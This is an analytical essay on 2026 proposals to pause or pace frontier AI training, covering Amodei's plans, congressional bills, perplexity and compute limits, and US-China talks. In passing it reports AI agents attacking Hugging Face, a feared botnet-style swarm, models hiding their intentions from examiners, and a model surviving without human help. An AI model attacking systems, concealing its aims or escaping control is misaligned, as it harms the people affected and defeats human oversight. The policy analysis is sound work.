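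Scher and colleagues argue that most people would notice little surveillance, since the rules exempt anyone with fewer than 16 H100s. Governments already place permanent inspectors in nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. They also argue that a race would be worse for freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. The exemption protects ordinary computer users, but researchers would face interviews, job tracking and bans on publication, possibly for decades. If training methods kept improving despite the bans, governments would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues say that extending this monitoring to home computers would be morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

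## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development instead of halting it

Scher and colleagues propose stopping large training runs until superintelligence can be made safe. In 2026, AI companies and American legislators mostly proposed pacing instead, which would slow development but let training continue. Supporters of pacing worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, because it could make progress too fast for anyone to check the results.

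### From the option of a pause to a request for tools

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, a paper in favor of giving the world the option to pause frontier AI development. Hahn replied that arms control never paused physics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the paper as arguably more important than the Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models, issued eight days later.

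In July, employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures, warned that their employers could be close to automating AI research and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Some of these people control training runs, unlike nearly all the signatories of the 2023 letter. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for the means to slow runs later but did not promise to slow any, so their request required no sacrifice from them.

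Some of them went further in added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

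### Amodei's three steps and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei went from asking for tools to proposing a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

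His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
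3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants to use the extra time for research on models that are now capable enough to study. He argues that doing this in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks even one or two more years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

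*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed Anthropic's Dario Amodei within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and officials in Washington called the whole thing a hoax. Yet on 29 September the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated industry-wide steps on outside evaluators similar to Anthropic's. The accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse to let the evaluators in without breaking any law.

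### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law based on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
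| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block dangerous models |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
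| Pacing the frontier | Block training or deployment of models that reach certain ability levels without matching gains in safety and security |

Two of these principles would let the government stop training, which no current American frontier AI law does. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had experienced something close to such a judgement call with the June directive.

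He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

Hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a looser proposal. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that they want a cap on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as the industry became more confident in its safety methods. They neither explained how anyone would enforce it nor mentioned a role for government. They argued that common standards would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to their competitors, a problem the July signatories had also described.

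### How a limit on the rate of progress would work

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody agrees on what pacing means. He separates pacing from safety regulation, since someone who opposes detailed safety rules might still want AI to advance slowly enough for cyberdefenders and legislators to react. He divides pacing mechanisms into three types and thinks lasting restraint would combine all three in sequence.

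| Type | What someone has to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Resources spent on making AI better | A cap on the share of compute a company spends on frontier research, as in California's SB 27 |
| Safety gate | Whether safeguards are good enough for the next step | Amodei's fifth principle |
| Speed limit | How much progress happens in a given time | A maximum gain in ability over a set period |

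Input limits are popular because compute is easy to count, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily. A safety gate is closer to what people care about, but it relies on judgements that experts will dispute. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers such disputes unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. Lifland would rather cap the compute used for AI research.

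Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit, although it is defined by time, not ability. It lengthens each round of self-improvement, and a fixed wait slows progress proportionally more as the rounds get shorter. Suppose a company needs 180 days to get from one model to the next. If it could not use the new model to help build its successor for the first 14 days, and work on the successor stopped during that time, the round would take 194 days, about 8% longer. If AI assistance had already cut the round to 30 days, the same wait would make it 47% longer.

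Real delays would be smaller than in this example, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. They could also use the new model for safety and security work, some of which would probably help with later models too. Embedded evaluators would have to check what employees were using the model for, because a regulator counting chips from outside could not.

### Can anyone measure the speed?

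OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure on 22 November. It is based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning. The model reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging over many tokens gives the log-perplexity:

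log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

A log-perplexity of about 0.69 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower number means better predictions.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.02 would have taken about eleven months at the old rate and takes about seven weeks at the new one. A regulator that adjusted a limit once a year would be much too slow.

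Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree not to pass a certain limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better replacement for today's tools that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

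A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because it accounts for more efficient training methods. If a better method lets a developer get the same predictions from a tenth of the compute, the developer stays under the compute threshold but still reaches the perplexity limit. Such efficiency gains can matter a lot, as they did with GPT-5.

But the measure leaves out any gains made after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

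Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that a limit based on it would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, even though that has alignment problems of its own. He also warns that companies could use the time to find better ways to pretrain.

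Comparing perplexity across companies is also awkward. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. Davidmanheim points out that a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any given limit than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could deal with this fairly easily by testing every company's models on a shared dataset.

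They worry more about cheating. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would appear nowhere near the limit. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might go unnoticed, and some changes to training would leave honest experts unsure whether a company was cheating.

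Larsen and colleagues also expect an overhang. If companies keep discovering better methods but can't use them in a large run, the improvements pile up, and whoever breaks the limit first can use them all at once. Rivals could steal them in the meantime. Other ways to slow AI also create an overhang, since a company that moved its compute from research to serving customers could move it back. They still favour a perplexity limit, because it would do more harm than good only if the later rush outweighed the time gained. But they think further training of existing base models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on pretraining alone would probably not hold progress back for long.

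### The six-week delay, and the two or three days it may have bought

Along with his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

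By contrast, OpenAI paused that summer in response to its own accident, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position.

Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

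*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Lifland's group uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how a policy would change the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the group simulates a wide range of possible futures and reports the median delay. Here it modelled a six-week pause in pretraining while the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks the result is a slight underestimate.

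Two or three days out of 42 is plausible, though it seems very low. Researchers who can't start a large run in November can still test new methods on smaller ones, so the run that begins in January will be better than the one they postponed. They can also keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning. The delay would probably have a much larger effect if the research stopped as well.

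The estimate means that everyone outside Anthropic, including legislators and other companies' safety teams, gained almost no time. Anthropic itself gained more than two or three days of safety work, because the staff it moved had the full six weeks to fix security problems, and those repairs will last. Amodei's description may be fair in commercial terms, since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

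A waiting period does better because it applies to every new model. The AI Futures Project compared the options using two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Policy | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

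These figures assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumed, generously, that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. An actual law would start later, and companies would argue about which improvements were large enough to count.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

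| Proposal | What it adds or leaves out |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow; puts government evaluators inside AI companies; makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

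The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, and its power to limit the growth of capabilities is pacing in the full sense. It also has one Republican backer. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei estimates that the botnet he warns about could arrive by September 2027. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

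The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would protect the public better from dangerous products than from recursive self-improvement. A company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so a check at release comes too late to slow that research. To slow it, the regulator would have to find out about the model in time and use its separate power to block models.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model without having set binding safety standards. The government could then respond quickly to a danger nobody had foreseen, but developers would have to guess what the regulator might object to, as they did after the June directive.

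Leicht expects Congress or the president to try to slow AI soon, whether or not a good method is ready. He thinks that if nobody has prepared one, officials will use blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models. This is a good argument for working out the details now, even for people who hope the government never uses them.

### What the United States and China agreed

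Amodei's third step depends on China. In September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel does not limit what either country may train, but it could help if one country's AI agents attacked computers in the other, because officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

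Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to China, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

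China's public response is therefore friendly to the general idea of human control over AI, but does not amount to accepting a slower pace, since a government can promise such control without slowing any training runs. China would also have good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's plan. He wants to cooperate with China on safety while tightening controls on its chip supply, which the Chinese government could easily see as a request to stay behind.

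### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that China has also joined, as in the draft treaty. The benefits are real, and Amodei has personal reasons to care about them because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the benefits justify accepting a risk only if it is small enough, so his argument depends mostly on the third reason.

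Amodei's critics disagree with him most on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then as slowly as the competition allowed.

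It is also unclear why pacing should be so much more feasible than a pause if Barnett is right that both need largely the same mechanisms. Pacing's main advantage is that companies lose less from it than from a pause, so they have less reason to fight it in court or to cheat.

### Should companies set their own pace?

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) answered the September essay within days. Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the harms of AI. But he doesn't trust the AI industry to restrain itself, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties.

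The November essay partly answers this objection, because Amodei now asks for mandatory evaluators and a government able to block training. But until such a law exists, Karpf is right about the voluntary steps. Amodei recommended that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes this to pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

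Anthropic could reasonably answer that a long wait hurts a company much more when its competitors don't have to wait too. That is probably true, and it is the best reason not to let companies decide how long to wait. Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

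### Is pacing too weak, or a gift to rivals?

Mowshowitz supports several of Amodei's proposals, including continued liability and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. But he criticizes Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of being a leading company so that others copy its safety practices. He thinks the practices at the "top" are still "woefully inadequate" and that the company's success encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence.

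Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, but he argues that the strategy works. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This may well spread good habits between laboratories, but it is less likely to spread a long delay, which would hurt a company far more than publishing a safety report would.

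Others fear that any slowdown will help China. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, chiefly export controls. Leicht thinks politicians in Washington no longer accept "but China" as a sufficient reason to do nothing.

This answer is convincing for a delay of six weeks, but less so for the extra year or two that Amodei says he needs for alignment research. By his own account, American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If the United States slowed down by a year or two and China did not, the lead would probably be gone before the research was finished. Export controls might extend the lead somewhat. Otherwise China would have to slow down as well, which it did not agree to do in Shenzhen.

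## Can a decree do more than meet an urgent, short-term need?

Suppose the US government banned large training runs tomorrow. The order would probably work at first, since Italy and the Commerce Department both took models off the market within hours. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that the ban would make anyone safer for long. The argument goes like this:

1. A decree can stop an activity quickly.
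2. It leaves people with the knowledge of how to carry on, strong reasons to want to, and rivals whom the decree doesn't bind.
3. Over time, these wear the decree down.
4. A decree can therefore buy time in an emergency, but lasting safety has to come from somewhere else.

If Washington had banned GPT-5 in 2023, OpenAI's researchers would still have known how they built GPT-4, customers would still have wanted something better, and Chinese developers would have carried on. Earlier moratoria also seem to show that a decree alone does not settle the longer-term problem. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 ended in a rush of postponed tests, and Canada's cod closure, intended to last two years, lasted almost 32 because nobody had planned what would follow it.

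But almost every prohibition leaves the knowledge and the motives in place. Chemists still know how to make nerve gas, yet most governments comply with the ban on chemical weapons. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, rejected this comparison in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Belrose argued that human-level AI would be the most useful invention ever made and would give a far greater military advantage than chemical weapons. That is a fair reason to expect more pressure on an AI ban, but it doesn't show that the ban must fail.

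The argument's weak point is its assumption that nobody maintains the decree. The Montreal Protocol is also a set of government prohibitions, and its members have kept it working since 1989 by revising it. The sceptic's conclusion is close to right for a single order with a fixed limit, but it doesn't follow for a rule that comes with inspectors, funding and the power to change the limit. For AI, the practical question is how quickly a decree loses its effect, which can be estimated roughly for a compute threshold.

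### How fast a fixed compute threshold erodes

Say that training a model with some dangerous ability takes *k* times as much compute as the law allows, and that better methods divide the compute needed by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the model needs *k*/*g*ᵗ times the threshold. It fits under the threshold when that ratio falls to 1, which happens after

t = ln *k* / ln *g*

The estimates of *g* that Barnett cites range from 3 to 60. If a dangerous model needs ten times the threshold, the law delays it by about 2.1 years when *g* is 3 and 6.7 months when *g* is 60. The table adds a middle value for *g* and two larger gaps between the threshold and what the dangerous model needs. A gap of 500 is roughly the ratio of the compute used for Grok 4 to the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

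| Compute needed, as a multiple of the threshold | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 6.7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13.5 months |
| 500 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 18 months |

Making the threshold ten times lower outlaws many more training runs, but it adds only 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and less than seven months if *g* is 60.

These dates are very rough. The estimates of *g* differ twentyfold, and *k* is unknown because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. A halt could also change *g*. Researchers test some new methods in large runs, so banning those runs might slow progress on methods a little. AI systems that do research could speed up that progress by much more, and they would not need a forbidden training run.

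Governments could lower the threshold each year to keep pace, as Yudkowsky proposed. If *g* is 3, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. By the draft treaty's figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape registration, could exceed that limit in about three days. The regulator would therefore have to register smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

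### Why limits on research matter so much

In the formula, slowing the improvement of methods extends protection more than tightening the threshold does. With a tenfold gap, cutting *g* from 3 to 1.5 extends the period of protection from 2.1 years to 5.7, and cutting it to 1.2 extends it to 12.6. If methods stopped improving, a fixed threshold would hold for as long as governments could enforce it.

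This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress "for more than a few months". Without them, a compute threshold is only a short-term emergency measure.

Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that algorithmic research is harder to monitor and restrict than chips, so any compute that escapes the rules becomes more powerful as methods improve. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) If methods improved threefold a year, after three years a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could match Grok 4 in about seven months of training instead of 16 years.

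Carlsmith adds the condition that the cheater must know the best current methods. A law that only stopped researchers from publishing would therefore still do some good if laboratories could also keep their methods from spies.

Barnett sees other ways research limits could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centres is unlikely to open its classified research programmes either, so its rivals would suspect a secret programme whether or not one existed. But so few people can advance frontier research that a government might struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed.

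That last advantage disappears once AI systems can do the research, because from the outside, a thousand copies of a model working on better training methods look like any other customer's workload.

### Would a halt end in a jump?

In 2023, one of Belrose's main objections to a pause was compute overhang, the computing capacity that builds up during a halt. Most proposals at the time covered training but not the development of better chips. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Belrose expected this to continue, which would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty.

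That rate would hardly matter in a short halt, since it would bring only about a 1.7-fold improvement in two years. But total AI compute grows much faster than its price falls, because companies also spend more. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows 16-fold in two years. If methods also improved threefold a year, what developers could achieve would grow about 144-fold over the same period. That is more than the step between early GPT generations, so a developer coming out of a two-year halt might skip a generation.

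The developer would still be no further ahead than it would have been without a halt. In Belrose's account, the harm comes from losing the steps in between. When each new system is only slightly more powerful than the last, researchers can find and fix its faults, then use the tested system to help check its successor. After a jump, they have to get a much stronger system right with less practice.

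The size of the jump depends largely on whether companies keep buying chips they can't use for training. They would still need chips to run existing models, so some growth would continue. But much of today's spending is a bet on better models, which a long halt would make less attractive. In a reply published with *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, Leicht predicts that developers would be hurt substantially and that some compute would go to other uses. The draft treaty's cap on chip production would shrink the jump further.

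Leicht argues that the overhang is small today because developers are using chips about as fast as they can get them, and counts this as a reason to continue AI development. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds that overhang hardly matters, because taking humans out of AI research will speed up progress far more than a stockpile of chips could. But the two effects are linked. Automated researchers need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so a stockpile would speed them up as well.

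Governments could reduce the jump by raising the threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once. Belrose accepts that this would help, but doubts politicians would manage it. If some countries stayed outside the halt, pressure to end it quickly would grow as they caught up. This is a good objection to a halt by one country, but a much weaker one to a halt that covers both the United States and China, because neither would have a close rival forcing it to hurry.

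### What is the time for?

In the 2023 debate, even people who had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause did not want to defend a pause alone, because developers would resume where they had stopped, with more chips. To do more than delay training, a halt has to produce something that would not have existed without it.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been useless. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers could not study how to prevent such behavior. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

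Belrose had made a similar point about the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020. With no general-purpose system to experiment on, safety researchers mostly did theory, and Belrose thinks much of it turned out to be useless or misleading. By this reasoning, a pause at GPT-4's level would have brought another period like that.

The argument is strong for technical alignment research but weaker for the pause proposed in 2023 as a whole, because the Future of Life Institute also wanted governments to use the pause to set up regulators and track computing capacity. Neither task needed a better model than GPT-4. Tamper-resistant chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, by the draft treaty's estimate, so governments might have had it by now if they had started work in spring 2023.

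But they did not need a halt to start. More than three years have passed since the letter, and no government has built such a system. Extra time alone would probably not have changed that. A pause might have made the work urgent, as the institute hoped, but it could also have removed the urgency, since officials tend to relax when an immediate danger seems under control.

Another problem with waiting for better models to study is that the same argument could justify postponing a halt at every stage, since researchers will nearly always learn more from the next generation than from the current one. The argument no longer holds once the next generation could do serious damage before anyone has finished studying it. The ideal halt would begin just before that point, when researchers have the best models they can study before the danger arrives.

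Nobody knows where that point is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In an earlier post, he had likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop, but he revised the 50 to 85 after reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, which he calls an optimistic assumption, six such waits would add at most 84 days.

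Lifland, unlike Amodei, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. This is the most important disagreement about the value of a halt, and there is little evidence to settle it because no one has ever aligned a superintelligent system.

A halt achieves more if the people it stops from training models move to safety work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company that pauses should move its staff to alignment and product improvement instead of dismissing them. The product work is a sensible concession, because a company with no income could not keep its safety researchers for long. Governments that order a halt would also have to consider income, because a ban that bankrupted the laboratories would scatter the people best placed to use the time.

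### The models that already exist

A ban on training does not affect the models companies have already trained. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were running on an existing model, so a ban on new training runs imposed the week before would not have stopped them.

Existing models can also improve. Belrose notes that language models do better when they can try out many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and that faster chips make this easier. According to Barnett, though, if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

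If somebody has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a halt may come too late, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Developers ordinarily spread the weights over many machines during training and save checkpoints. Barnett adds that an attacker could extract the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips, and that this would be easiest for the developer. A thief might also have taken a copy before inspectors arrived.

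A model that could survive without human help would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded.

A decree would be easiest to pass in an emergency, with a dangerous model already loose, but that is when a ban on training would help least. An order issued while the model is still only a plan could do far more, though officials would have less evidence to justify it.

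Leaving existing models alone spares customers and also lets researchers keep studying those models. A comment on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* disputes the claim that science would stall in a pause, and points out that only work at the frontier would stop.

### A short pause as the first stage of a lasting one

Barnett and Scher accept much of the sceptic's account but draw a different conclusion. In their three-stage plan for a halt, governments first deal with any immediate danger, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer, then impose a short-term pause of months to years, and finally a moratorium lasting years or longer. The short pause is necessary because the machinery for a lasting one "will not be ready immediately". On this plan, an emergency order only has to last until something better can replace it.

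One proposed answer to the danger of a rushed order is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI on demand. Governments would build it in advance and could limit its use, for instance by halting only some activities or halting them only temporarily. Even people who think a halt is unnecessary today could support having the option.

Much of the design of a halt is still missing. Barnett and Scher's roughly 400 research questions include whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow, under what legal powers and through what chain of command, and how to balance false alarms against acting too late. They concede that no historical precedent fits well, because most technologies that governments have banned offered only modest short-term benefits, while AI is very useful right up to the point where it has to stop.

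Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could pause alone if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate with China. Pausing would be a sacrifice, so China would have more reason to believe that the United States was sincere about the risks. If the lead were small, the two countries would have to pause together.

Irving defends a similar idea for a single company. The company would announce that it had stopped working on more capable models, try to persuade others to do the same, and resume if they did not. This partly answers the worry about giving rivals an advantage, because the company risks only a limited amount of its lead. But it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were following, and Irving admits that companies rarely act on such evidence.

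The proposal was a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised campaigners for focusing on unilateral pauses. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause, so the dispute was partly about tactics.

Leicht doubts that a short pause would lead to a good outcome. He expects that the coalition able to pass one would include many people who dislike AI for other reasons. They would have little interest in the difficult parts, such as international inspections, and could get what they wanted from a purely American ban. By the time safety advocates realised that nobody was going to extend the ban to other countries, it would be too late to stop it.

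This is a serious risk, since a ban that covers one country and has no plan for the next stage is the kind of decree the sceptic has in mind. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the danger exists only if safety advocates are strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms, which seems unlikely. A comment on the post points out that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres does have an international side, since it would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable protections. A stop on building data centres would also limit the compute overhang at home, which a simple cap on training runs would not.

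Preparation makes Barnett and Scher's plan plausible, and most of it has to happen before anyone gives the order. If the emergency came this winter, governments would have the first stage and very little of the second.

### Could a halt last forever?

Some critics worry that a temporary halt would become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, the German government announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out of nuclear power.

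An AI halt could go the same way for several reasons. If developers had to prove a new model was safe, they might never succeed, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. The compute overhang would grow each year, so lifting the halt would look increasingly dangerous. People who feared for their jobs might also want to keep the halt, whatever the state of safety research.

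Belrose's larger fear is that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide halt would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The essay refers readers to Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*) for the full case. The erosion of compute thresholds makes this fear easier to understand, because eventually the halt will either collapse or require extreme surveillance of small clusters. Limits on research would delay that choice but would restrict researchers from the start.

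Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it hard to take seriously the worry that a pause would become permanent. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it, and the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

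In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that restarting would be harder than that. Wolajacy thinks AI's progress is driven only by steady improvement in chips and a huge rise in investment that depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would scare off investors and probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

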